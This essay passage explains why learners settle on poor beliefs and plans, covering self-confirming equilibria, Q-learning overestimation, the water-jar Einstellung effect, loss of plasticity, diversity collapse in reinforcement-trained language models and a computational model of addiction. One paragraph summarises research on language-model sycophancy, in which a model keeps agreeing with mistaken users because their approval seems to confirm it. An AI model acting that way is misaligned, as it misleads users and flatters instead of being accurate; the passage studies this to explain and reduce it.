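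Greater general ability is unlikely to explain the children's success, because adults have many cognitive advantages over children. But the task was designed so that exploring produced knowledge, and the children risked more of the losses that the adults avoided. Adult caution may be better when a mistake can injure the learner.

Gopnik's review *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) describes an experiment in which young rats approached a cue that led to a shock rather than one that gave them no information, while adult rats did the opposite. The young rats were especially likely to approach the shock cue when their mother was present, and researchers have since found the same in preschool children. This fits Sloman and Chappell's trade-off, in which helpless young can risk learning by trial because a parent protects them.

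### Beliefs that fit their own evidence

The person who opens only red packages is in what economists call a *self-confirming equilibrium*. An agent in this position does what is best according to its beliefs, and everything it then observes agrees with those beliefs. It can still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) applies a similar idea to beliefs about causes. Its agent considers several causal models, each an account of which things affect which, and assigns a probability to each. The agent acts on these beliefs, sees some of the results and updates the probabilities. It is in a *steady state* if its beliefs can explain the results of the action that looks best given those beliefs. It then has no reason to revise them, so the same action continues to look best.

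Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with an invented tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe takes every sunrise as proof that the ritual works, although these sunrises are no evidence for it. After an observation, an agent should multiply the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that observation. "The ritual makes the sun rise" and "the sun rises anyway" both predict a sunrise after the ritual with certainty, so the ratio is 1, and someone who started out 90 per cent sure that the ritual works should still be 90 per cent sure after 10,000 sunrises.

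Suppose a tribe believes that the world will go dark unless it performs a ritual. Skipping the ritual once would settle the question, but the belief makes that experiment look too dangerous to try.

Halpern and colleagues contrast the tribe with a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras for the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more than before. The governor could not explain the increase with his model, so he had to give the model up.

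When an agent observes something it had considered impossible, the observation rules out every model it believed in but may not show which model is correct. Ordinary updating provides no guidance in this case, so Halpern and colleagues give their agent fallback beliefs. They show that the agent may still never reach the truth or settle on one way of behaving, however long it continues.

### When the agent cannot represent the truth

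The tribe could have learned the truth by skipping a single ritual. Other agents cannot learn the truth from any amount of evidence, because it is not among the possibilities they can consider. Economists call such an agent's set of models *misspecified*. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, the agent uses whichever of its models best fits its experience and takes the action that looks best under that model. This action keeps producing experience that the same model fits best.

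Suppose that opening a blue square in the package task loses 2 points instead of 1, and that the learner can distinguish colours but cannot represent an effect of shape. It could open blue packages for years, losing 2 points on half of them and gaining 1 on the other half, and it would correctly conclude that they lose half a point on average. It would then avoid all blue packages, including the round ones. Exploration would have corrected the mistake in the original task, but it would not help this learner, which would treat the effect of shape as random noise.

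The condition for the best-fitting models can be written in one line:

Θ*(π) = arg min_θ Σₐ π(a) · D(Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a))

Here π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, Q(·|a) gives the true probabilities of its outcomes, and Q_θ(·|a) gives the probabilities predicted by model θ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how much the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones, and is zero only if they are the same. π(a) is zero for an action the agent never takes, so a model can be completely wrong about that action without fitting any worse. In a self-confirming equilibrium the sum can be zero, because all the model's errors are about actions the agent doesn't take. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium the sum can stay above zero, as long as none of the agent's other models fits better.

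*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) uses this theory to explain why some faults of language models survive training. One is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Suppose a model learns from human approval and cannot represent the difference between approval and accuracy. When it agrees with mistaken users and they approve, the feedback fits the view that agreeing is correct, so the model keeps agreeing.

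An agent does not always settle on one behaviour. Xu and colleagues use a broader idea, *Berk–Nash rationalisability*, to find every action that could persist. They start with all possible actions, remove any that no belief learned from the remaining actions would justify, and repeat until no more can be removed. The actions left can include two that the agent alternates between, because each produces experience that makes the other look better. In their model of sycophancy, the rewards determine whether the agent settles into sycophancy or alternates between behaviours.

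Xu and colleagues also tested models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They report that safe behaviour appeared only within narrow ranges of reward settings, and that safety did not rise steadily with larger rewards. They conclude that developers should shape what an agent can believe as well as what it is rewarded for.

The main theorem applies only to an agent in an unchanging environment whose beliefs settle on its best-fitting models and whose actions become optimal given those beliefs. It is uncertain how closely a language model matches this description, because nobody can list the world models it can represent. The experiments measured behaviour, so they can show that the theory's predictions hold, but not that a misspecified belief caused the behaviour.

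### Retraining on data the system has influenced

A developer can create a similar trap by repeatedly retraining a system on data from its own use. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) describes a hypothetical shopping assistant that often finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more, so its developers collect more Amazon pages and use them to improve the simulated web they train it on. The assistant gets better at using Amazon, earns more reward there and visits even more often. Eventually it stops visiting other sites, even though they may have much better deals.

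By this point, the assistant's preference is partly justified. It gets better results on Amazon because it has practised there. A fair comparison of its current results across several sites might therefore still favour Amazon, and the assistant would need practice on the other sites to show what it could have achieved there.

Jiang and colleagues describe the end of this process as a *fixed point*:

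θ* = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)}[L(Z, θ)]

θ stands for the system's weights, L(Z, θ) for its error on data Z, and D(θ*) for the data that result when a system with weights θ* is in use. The equation says that the weights θ* already give the lowest average error on the data they help to produce. Retraining on more of the same data gives the developers no reason to change them. All the candidate weights compete on data shaped by θ*, so the equation never considers what the system might have learned if it had behaved differently.

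A perfect system would be at a fixed point, but a system can also pass every check against its own data and stop changing while it is still far from the best solution. Jiang and colleagues think ordinary exploration may be enough to get a system out of a bad fixed point within a limited simulator. But exploring the simulator cannot teach the assistant about websites that the simulator doesn't contain, so they want developers to keep looking for new data on which the system does badly.

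The shopping assistant is a thought experiment, but the problem is common. A lender, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it wrongly turns down a whole group of applicants, it never sees the repayments that would have shown the mistake.

### How often language-model agents get stuck

Agents built on language models can also get stuck while still receiving useful evidence, because they misread it. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) study agents that must solve a problem by asking questions. They define a *belief-trap region* as a set of beliefs that an agent cannot leave once it enters, and in which further questions bring it no closer to the truth on average.

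Their proof that such regions exist assumes that an agent makes larger errors in updating its beliefs the further those beliefs are from the truth. To check this, they collected more than 150,000 samples from Qwen-2.5 models and found the expected pattern in both models they plotted. Nobody can read a model's beliefs directly, so they used the estimates that the models reported, with a standard formula standing in for perfect updating.

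In the task behind those samples, the agent works out a user's taste in films by asking which of two films the user prefers, and reports its estimate after each answer. Zou and colleagues counted an agent as trapped if its estimate moved away from the user's true taste twice in a row. They measured how often this happened with different numbers of films to compare.

| Size of Qwen-2.5 model | Trapped with 10 films | Trapped with 30 films |
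|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion weights | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| 14 billion weights | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| 32 billion weights | 38.0% | 46.3% |

Trapping was more common at every model size when there were more films to compare, perhaps because agents could ask more redundant questions. Larger models did not always do better. An agent whose estimate gets worse twice might still recover, so these percentages don't show how many agents were stuck for good. Zou and colleagues also used different signs of trapping for different tasks. In a number-guessing game, they counted an agent as trapped after one guess that earlier answers had ruled out.

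Trapping can also distort what a model learns from its training. A long run of useless questions at the end of a failed attempt can lower the credit that training assigns to good questions near the start, so training may discourage the model from asking them. Zou and colleagues tested this on a task in which the agent identifies hidden circuits from a list of candidates. They ended each training attempt after three turns in which the agent had ruled out no candidates, and its accuracy after training rose from 61.7 to 77.8 per cent. Ending attempts at random, with a 10 per cent chance at each step, raised it to 69 per cent, so some of the gain may have come just from shorter attempts.

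Much newer models also get stuck. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, use *belief trapping* to mean that an agent keeps acting without making meaningful progress towards its goal. Their system makes the agent keep an explicit record of what it believes and what it still needs to find out or do. From the agent's last eight updates, the system calculates a health score:

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

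P is the share of open requirements that stayed open throughout, S is the share of updates that brought no progress, and R measures how often the agent returned to an earlier view of the problem. The agent counts as trapped if H is 0.25 or lower. If all its requirements are still open, it counts as trapped when at least six of eight updates brought no progress.

Luo and colleagues tested this on RCA-100, a set of 103 cases in which an agent must find out what went wrong in a computer system. They detected trapping in 74 per cent of attempts with the model Kimi-K3 and 53 per cent with GLM-5.3. Both models ran inside a system that also tried to free them when they got stuck, so the rates might differ for agents without such help.

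These figures measure stalling, not false belief. In diagnosis tasks, any large enough change in the agent's confidence counted as progress, even a change towards the wrong answer. An agent could therefore go straight to a false diagnosis without being counted as trapped. Kimi-K3 was trapped more often than GLM-5.3 but solved slightly more cases, 51.5 per cent against 49.5.

In one case, Kimi-K3 was investigating slow requests to an inventory service and could not tell whether the service was waiting for its database or processing slowly. It kept searching the logs, but the evidence it found fitted both explanations. The system detected that the agent was stuck and prompted it to look for evidence that would distinguish between them. After three more unproductive steps, the agent checked processor activity, found that it had risen during the incident, and correctly traced the fault to a shortage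 of memory in the service.

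## How learners settle on poor plans

A driver who takes a slow route for years when a faster one is two streets away has a poor plan. Agents settle on such plans mainly because wrong value estimates make an inferior plan look best, or because they stop searching after an early success, before finding a better one.

### Why the best-looking option is overrated

An agent that learns the values of actions usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest one is probably highest partly because its error raised it. It is therefore too high on average, even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the object's value.

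Suppose an agent has ten actions in every situation, all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten errors averages about 1.54, so a situation worth 0 looks on average as if it is worth about 1.54.

The overstatement grows when the agent builds estimates on one another. Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions, moves each estimate towards this target:

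r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of taking action a′ in the next situation s′, and the target uses the highest of these estimates. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward r is always 0. After the first round, the highest estimate in each situation averages 1.54. In the second round, the targets are 0.9 × 1.54 too high, and picking the highest of ten noisy estimates adds another 1.54, for a total of about 2.9. The third round raises the total to about 4.2. If the errors stay the same size, the overstatement B levels off where B = 1.54 + 0.9B, which gives 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or about 15. If the errors shrink as the agent gains experience, the overstatement shrinks too, but slowly.

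An agent that overrates all ten of its actions by 15 still ranks them correctly. But if the actions are worth nothing and it is offered a guaranteed reward of 5 to leave, it will stay and get nothing. Overstatement also differs between situations, partly because it tends to grow with the number of actions. If the errors in the agent's estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest error averages 0.56 for two actions and 1.54 for ten. An agent that judges a room by its highest estimate would then, on average, value a room with two actions worth 0.5 each at about 1.06 and a room with ten worthless actions at 1.54.

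*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated the problem with roulette. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or leave the table for a payoff of zero. It updated its estimate for every bet 100,000 times. With one common choice of step size, Q-learning still estimated every bet to be worth between $22.63 and $22.67. Larger steps lowered the estimates to about $9.60. Q-learning provably reaches the correct values eventually under certain conditions, but 100,000 updates per bet were far too few.

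A learning program can overestimate the value of its actions even when, unlike in roulette, its environment involves no chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes a program that learned to play deterministic Atari games. Its neural network's errors were enough to cause overestimates, some of them vast. In two games with extreme overestimates, the program's scores fell when the overestimates began.

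### Two estimates instead of one

Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on separate experiences. For each update, the agent uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. In the ten-action example, the first set probably overestimates the chosen action. The second set's error for that action is independent and averages 0, so the agent values the situation correctly on average.

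Double estimation can make values too low when some actions are better than others. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the action with the higher estimate in one set picks the worse action about 24 per cent of the time, so the chosen action's estimate in the other set averages 0.76. Taking the higher of two single estimates gives an average of 1.20. The better action's true value is 1, so double estimation is slightly further off in this case.

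An agent can choose well even with inaccurate values, though, if it ranks its actions correctly. Van Hasselt compared double estimation with Q-learning in a small maze where each step before the exit gave a reward of either +10 or −12, with equal chances, and reaching the exit gave 5. The best plan was to leave by the shortest path. Double estimation collected much more reward than Q-learning, although after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting square's value was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's.

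For the Atari program, van Hasselt and colleagues let the current network choose the action and an older copy of the same network estimate its value. This reduced the overestimates and raised scores on several games. But the two networks are not independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the method as only a partial solution.

### Learning from a fixed record

The diner who overrated a restaurant corrected the mistake by going back, but an agent that learns only from a record of someone else's actions cannot try anything for itself. Developers want to train agents this way when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as with self-driving cars.

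If a Q-learning network is trained on a record of expert driving in which nobody swerves off the road, its estimate of the value of swerving is little more than a guess. Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate among all possible actions, so a high enough guess raises the estimated value of every situation from which the car could swerve. The error then spreads to earlier situations. Training on this record can't correct the error, because the record contains no swerves.

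Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, called this *bootstrapping error* and gave a limit on how it builds up:

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

ζₖ is the total error in an estimate after round k, δₖ is the new error from that round, and E is the average over the situations that may come next. If γ is 0.9 and each round adds an error of at most 1, the total can approach 10. For actions outside the record, the new errors may be much larger than 1, since training never directly reduces them.

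More data of the same kind does not fix the problem. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated running robot from a record of expert runs. Its value estimates became hugely positive while its actual returns were negative, and a larger record did not close the gap. Ordinary methods often did better with records of random behaviour than with expert ones, because random behaviour includes every kind of action and its consequences, while an expert's record doesn't show what happens after a mistake.

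Their remedy, BEAR, restricts the agent to actions that have more than negligible probability in the record, but lets it take them more or less often than the record does. If the recorded driver turned left and right equally often at a junction, BEAR can learn to always turn left, while a method that copied the frequencies would keep turning at random. BEAR also keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest when it improves its policy. When trained on a million steps recorded from a half-trained agent, it clearly outperformed both an ordinary method and an earlier one that stayed closer to the recorded behaviour.

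Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that BEAR's performance still sometimes got worse in long training runs, and that restricting an agent's choice of actions can make it too cautious. An agent that avoids every unrecorded action will miss any shortcut that nobody in the record took.

### The water jars

Even an agent with accurate values can settle on a poor plan if it stops looking once something works. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in people in 1942, using puzzles about measuring out an amount of water with three jars. In a typical problem, reproduced in *Mind the Trap* (2012), the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. Luchins gave people several problems that needed this sequence, then "critical" problems that could be solved either this way or by a much shorter method. With jars of 23,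 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, the old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. Many people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people who had not practised it used the short one. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from the German word for a mental set.

Luchins claimed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil tested this claim with 81 students in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009). After up to 40 practice problems, the students received two critical problems, then one solvable only by the short method, then two more critical problems.

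| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both early critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that needed the short method | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Each group had only about 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline is clear. On the early critical problems, 79 of the 81 students got both answers right. The long method still worked, so no failure prompted them to look for another. When it failed, many students found the short method and kept using it. Among those who had done ten practice problems, use of the short method rose from 0 to 60 per cent. But more than half of the students who had done 40 practice problems could not solve a simple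 subtraction that nearly all students without practice solved.

Psychologists disagree about why people don't use the shorter solution. Bilalić and McLeod (2014) recorded the eye movements of skilled chess players and concluded that a familiar solution makes people "literally blind" to details that would lead them to a better one. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (2022) used a different task and found that people could detect the alternative. It attributed their persistence with the familiar strategy to how they understood the problem and to their unwillingness to explore. The package experiment did not establish which explanation is correct.

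The effect can be large even in experts. According to *Inflexibility of experts—reality or myth?*, when a familiar but inferior solution was present, chess experts solved problems only about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest experts were the least affected, so greater skill seems to offer some protection, even though repeating a single method increases the effect.

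Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reports that more than half of Luchins's subjects broke the habit and found the short solution after he told them "Don't be blind." They evidently had the ability to find it. But such a warning is easy to give only when somebody already knows that a better solution exists.

### When a plan is good enough

Bilalić and McLeod point out that someone who has found a good way to peel garlic has no reason to try new techniques with every clove. An agent that insisted on the best possible plan for everything would spend its life searching. Whether to search again depends on a simple comparison:

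n × p × s > c

Here n is the number of times the agent expects to use the plan, p is the chance that a search will find a better one, s is what the better plan would save each time, and c is what the agent would lose by searching. Suppose the driver would lose 30 minutes in total by trying out side streets, with a 1 in 4 chance of finding a route that saves 4 minutes. The search would then save an average of 1 minute on each later trip. A visitor who will make the trip ten times should stick with the familiar route, but a commuter who will make it 500 times should explore.

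The existence of a faster route therefore doesn't make the visitor's choice unreasonable. The commuter's case is harder to judge if the commuter wrongly thinks that the chance of finding a better route is 1 in 100. The expected saving is then only 20 minutes over 500 trips, so keeping the current route is reasonable given that belief. The plan is still poor, because a much better one is available and worth the search, but the mistake is in the belief about p.

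The water-jar students had little to gain from looking for a shorter method on the early critical problems. Only a few problems remained, and practice had made the long method faster. Students given one practice problem solved it in 32 seconds, while those given forty solved their last one in 18 seconds. These reasons don't justify keeping to the long method on the problem where it failed, since students who did so got no answer.

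Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human thinking in general as the optimal use of limited computational resources. This view helps correct the tendency to call every shortcut an error. But it explains little unless someone separately measures how much time and effort thinking takes, because almost any bad choice looks efficient if we assume that a better one would have taken enough time and effort.

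### Habits that outlast their reward

Another way to save effort is to act from habit, repeating an action without working out what it will bring. This becomes a poor plan when the outcome is no longer worth having. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents a computer model in which deliberation is slower than habit but more accurate.

Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), devised a test for this. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then they made the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so that the rats came to dislike them. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. Withholding the pellets was essential, because a rat that received one could learn that pressing now brings something unpleasant.

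An agent that relies only on stored values should keep pressing. The illness followed eating, not pressing, so the stored value of pressing still reflects the pellets the rat enjoyed. An agent that predicts the outcome and considers what it is worth now should press less, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed less, but extensively trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

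Extensive training does not always produce habits, though many textbook accounts of habit rest on the finding that it does. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) describes rats that could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a tone was on. They trained for 4, 22 or 66 sessions, and even those with 66 pressed less once the pellets had made them ill. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) notes that many other studies found no habit after extensive training. Habits can also form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. Rats still took account of the food's value after one session, but stopped doing so within a few more. Repetition alone evidently doesn't determine when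 an action becomes a habit, and the signals that start the action seem to matter too.

### Networks that learn too much from the start

Artificial agents can also have the information they need for a better plan without using it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that some neural networks fitted their earliest experiences so closely that they could no longer learn properly from later ones. In an extreme test, the researchers let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone. The agent then trained normally but still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

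Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the failure came from a lack of good experience, since a poor agent collects poor data. They took a second agent, which had failed because it updated its networks nine times after every step, and gave its stored experience to a new agent with untrained networks. The new agent trained in the same way but improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it. It differs in this from the diner who never returns to an underrated restaurant, who lacks the evidence.

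The proposed remedy was to reset some or all of the network's weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Across three learning methods, resets raised the average of the middle half of scores by 26 to 34 per cent. They helped little on tasks where the agent had no trouble with its early experience. Deleting the stored experience as well badly hurt performance, so the agents benefited from discarding learned behaviour only if they kept their record of past events.

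### Networks that stop learning

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn, even if it hasn't trained unusually heavily on its first data. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*, as distinct from forgetting, which means doing worse on old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88 per cent of pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, or worse.

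In another test, a network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first its earlier training helped it outperform a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After 40 kinds the advantage began to disappear, and by 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the fresh network's.

Loss of plasticity can destroy a good plan even when the environment stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk forwards with a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every attempt. Most of the units in its network had become inactive.

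Dohare and colleagues prevented much of this with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny proportion of the least-used units to new random values. A penalty that kept the weights small also helped in many cases, although with the ant it made them so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) found that deep networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity. However, such networks cannot represent most interesting rules, so they are too limited for general use.

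Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models in these experiments because they judged that a systematic study would cost too much. But developers often train such models further with reinforcement learning before release, and this can narrow the range of things the models try.

### Fewer ways to solve a problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Researchers often measure the result with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model succeeds in a single attempt, while pass@64 measures what share of the problems it can solve given many attempts.

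Suppose a model solves one problem in 50 per cent of attempts and a second problem in 5 per cent. Its average pass@1 across the two problems is 27.5 per cent. With 64 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 96 per cent chance of solving the second, so its average pass@64 is about 98 per cent. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent but eliminates the rare approach that solved the second, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@64 falls to 50 per cent.

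*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes experiments by Yue and colleagues in which the original model, given enough attempts, solved more problems than its reinforcement-trained version. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-14B. After training, the model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose by 2.1 percentage points, while the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts (pass@64) fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that this kind of training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and adds essentially no new ones. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a small drop. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the whole decline might come from one problem.

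The loss was much larger when a model supplied its own feedback. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model isn't given the correct answers and is instead rewarded for matching its own most common answer. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems. Pass@1 barely changed, from 10.4 to 10.8 per cent, but pass@k fell from 35.5 to 14.9 per cent. If the most common answer is wrong, this reward discourages rarer, correct answers.

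Reinforcement does not always reduce what a model can solve. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, either with a common reinforcement method or by having it imitate the shortest of its own correct solutions. On hard problems, the reinforcement-trained model solved about as many as the original, while the imitating model solved significantly fewer. The two methods also moved three measures of variety in opposite directions, yet neither scored consistently higher on pass@8 or pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 8 or 32 attempts. A model can therefore lose variety without a clear change in pass@k.

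*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that a model may still score well on each answer after it has settled on a narrow range of them. So developers have to compare many outputs to notice how similar they have become.

How much variety a model's output keeps depends partly on what training rewards. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared models across 15 tasks. Models trained only with rewards for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the original model's variety on average, while those rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88 per cent. Models that had gone through the full process of training after the initial stage were less varied still, so reinforcement isn't the only cause. These models were also much better at many tasks, and for a user who wants one correct answer, that improvement may outweigh the lost variety. The loss matters more when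 a program can check many attempts, or when the model has to learn from further attempts, because training cannot reward a solution the model never tries.

One response is to reward a group of attempts for containing at least one success, so that training puts less pressure on the model to make them all alike. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, a simple version of this raised pass@k on AIME24 from 14.9 to 27.0 per cent, still well below the original 35.5. The model was still learning from its own majority answers, and the errors in them limited the recovery.

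*ExTra* (2026) instead adds a reward for novelty during training. In tests with the model Nemotron-1.5B, average pass@16 rose from 77.2 to 79.8 per cent and average pass@1 from 57.9 to 58.9. The gains were larger on AIME24, where pass@16 rose by 6.6 percentage points and pass@1 by 4.4. The extra variety therefore did not make single attempts less reliable on these tests.

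## Addiction as a failure of value learning

A learner that overrates an option usually finds out by choosing it again. People with addictions may choose the same drug thousands of times and still prefer it, often after the pleasure has faded and while saying they want to stop. One explanation is that the drug alters the learning signal itself, so the brain treats every dose as better than expected even when it isn't.

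Addiction is hard to define. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, the neuroscientist A. David Redish (2021) mentions two common descriptions: continued use despite a stated wish to stop, and continued use despite high costs. Demand for drugs tends to be *inelastic*, meaning that a higher price reduces it only a little. But demand for oxygen is also inelastic, and the poet Osip Mandelstam kept writing poetry after Stalin sent him to the gulag, though neither is an addiction. A persistent preference is harmful only if acting on it lowers the agent's long-run reward or welfare.

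### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells release to influence others. The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys while the monkeys learned that a signal, such as a picture, meant fruit juice was coming. According to *Disordered gambling*, the cells first fired when the juice arrived. With training, they came to fire at the signal instead. If the expected juice didn't come, they briefly stopped firing.

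The prediction error in the value rule, r + γV(s′) − V(s), follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the signal has a value of 1. The monkey can't tell when the signal will appear, so when it does, the expected reward rises from 0 to 1 and the error is 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

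Researchers noticed this match in the mid-1990s, according to *Nonhuman gamblers*, and Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague presented it in an influential 1997 paper. The match is imperfect, because dopamine cells slow down much less after a disappointment than they speed up after a pleasant surprise.

A prediction error also differs from pleasure. In Redish's example, someone who pays a soda machine for one soda and gets two will be keener to use the machine again. If they get only one, they still enjoy the drink but have nothing to learn from it.

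### A signal that prediction cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine levels directly, by blocking the process that clears dopamine away after its release. Nicotine and heroin raise them indirectly. In 2004, Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what should happen if this extra dopamine counts as prediction error. His equation for the error δ is

δ = max{γᵈ[r + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

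D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine, and d is the time the agent spends in situation s before moving on. Without a drug, D is 0 and Redish uses the ordinary error, which can be negative. With a drug, the error is the larger of D and a second amount, so it can never fall below D, however accurately the agent predicts the reward.

Suppose an agent already knows a natural reward worth 5. It also has access to a drug with a reward of 2 and a D of 1. The learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting, and the drug's value starts at 0.

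| Dose | Prediction error | Value of the drug afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 1.23 |
| 11 | 1.05 | 2.06 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 5.06 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.96 |

For the first 11 doses, the drug behaves much like any other reward, and the error shrinks as the agent learns. By then the drug's value has reached its true reward of 2, and learning should stop, but the value keeps rising by 0.1 with every dose. About 30 doses later it passes 5, and the agent now prefers the drug to the natural reward, even though it gives up 3 units each time it makes that choice.

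The result depends entirely on the floor in the equation. If the drug only added 1 to the ordinary error, the error would reach 0 once the drug's value was 3. The agent would permanently overrate the drug by 1 but still prefer the natural reward. So in this example, the harmful preference develops only if the drug produces an error signal that learning cannot reduce to 0.

The agent also has to take 41 doses before it values the drug above the natural reward. A greedy learner that already knew about the natural reward would never take the first dose. Redish's agent chooses each option in proportion to its value, so when it values the drug at 2 and the natural reward at 5, it takes the drug about 29 per cent of the time. This exploration gives the agent the doses that distort its values, and each dose makes the next more likely.

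Redish used a much smaller D in his simulations, 0.025 against a reward of 1. After several hundred choices, the agent still often picked a larger natural reward over the drug, but as it gained more experience, the natural reward had to be larger and larger for the agent to choose it. As the price rose, the number of natural rewards the agent bought fell nearly twice as steeply as the number of drug doses.

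Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value of a real drug grows without limit, because the brain adjusts to repeated doses. He tried a version of his model in which every dose made all dopamine signals 1 per cent weaker. In the worked example, the drug's value would then level off at about 11. The natural reward would lose some of its effect too, so the agent would still come to prefer the drug.

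### Does the error really persist?

The model makes several predictions that an ordinary learning model does not. One is that an experienced drug user should have two bursts of dopamine, the first at the cue that announces the drug and the second at the drug itself. Phillips and colleagues had already found both in rats trained to associate a sound and light with cocaine. A later study by Aragona and colleagues found the two bursts in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. *Disordered gambling* describes the results of tests in humans as less clear. Even in rats, a second burst shows only that cocaine still releases dopamine when the animal expects it, not that this dopamine keeps raising the drug's value, which the model also requires.

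An experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Redish describes in the later chapter, gives more direct evidence on this. Rats learned to press two levers that gave the same dose of cocaine. The researchers then took one lever away and reduced the dose from the other. The results did not fit the model, according to which the remaining lever should still have gained value, since even a small dose adds a positive error. An animal that simply learned what each lever delivered would have come to value the remaining lever less.

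The best-known test uses *blocking*. Once a rat has learned that a light always means food, it learns little about a tone later played with the light, because the light already predicts the food and there is no error left to learn from. If the reward is a drug instead, the error should never fall below D, so the rat should learn about the tone too.

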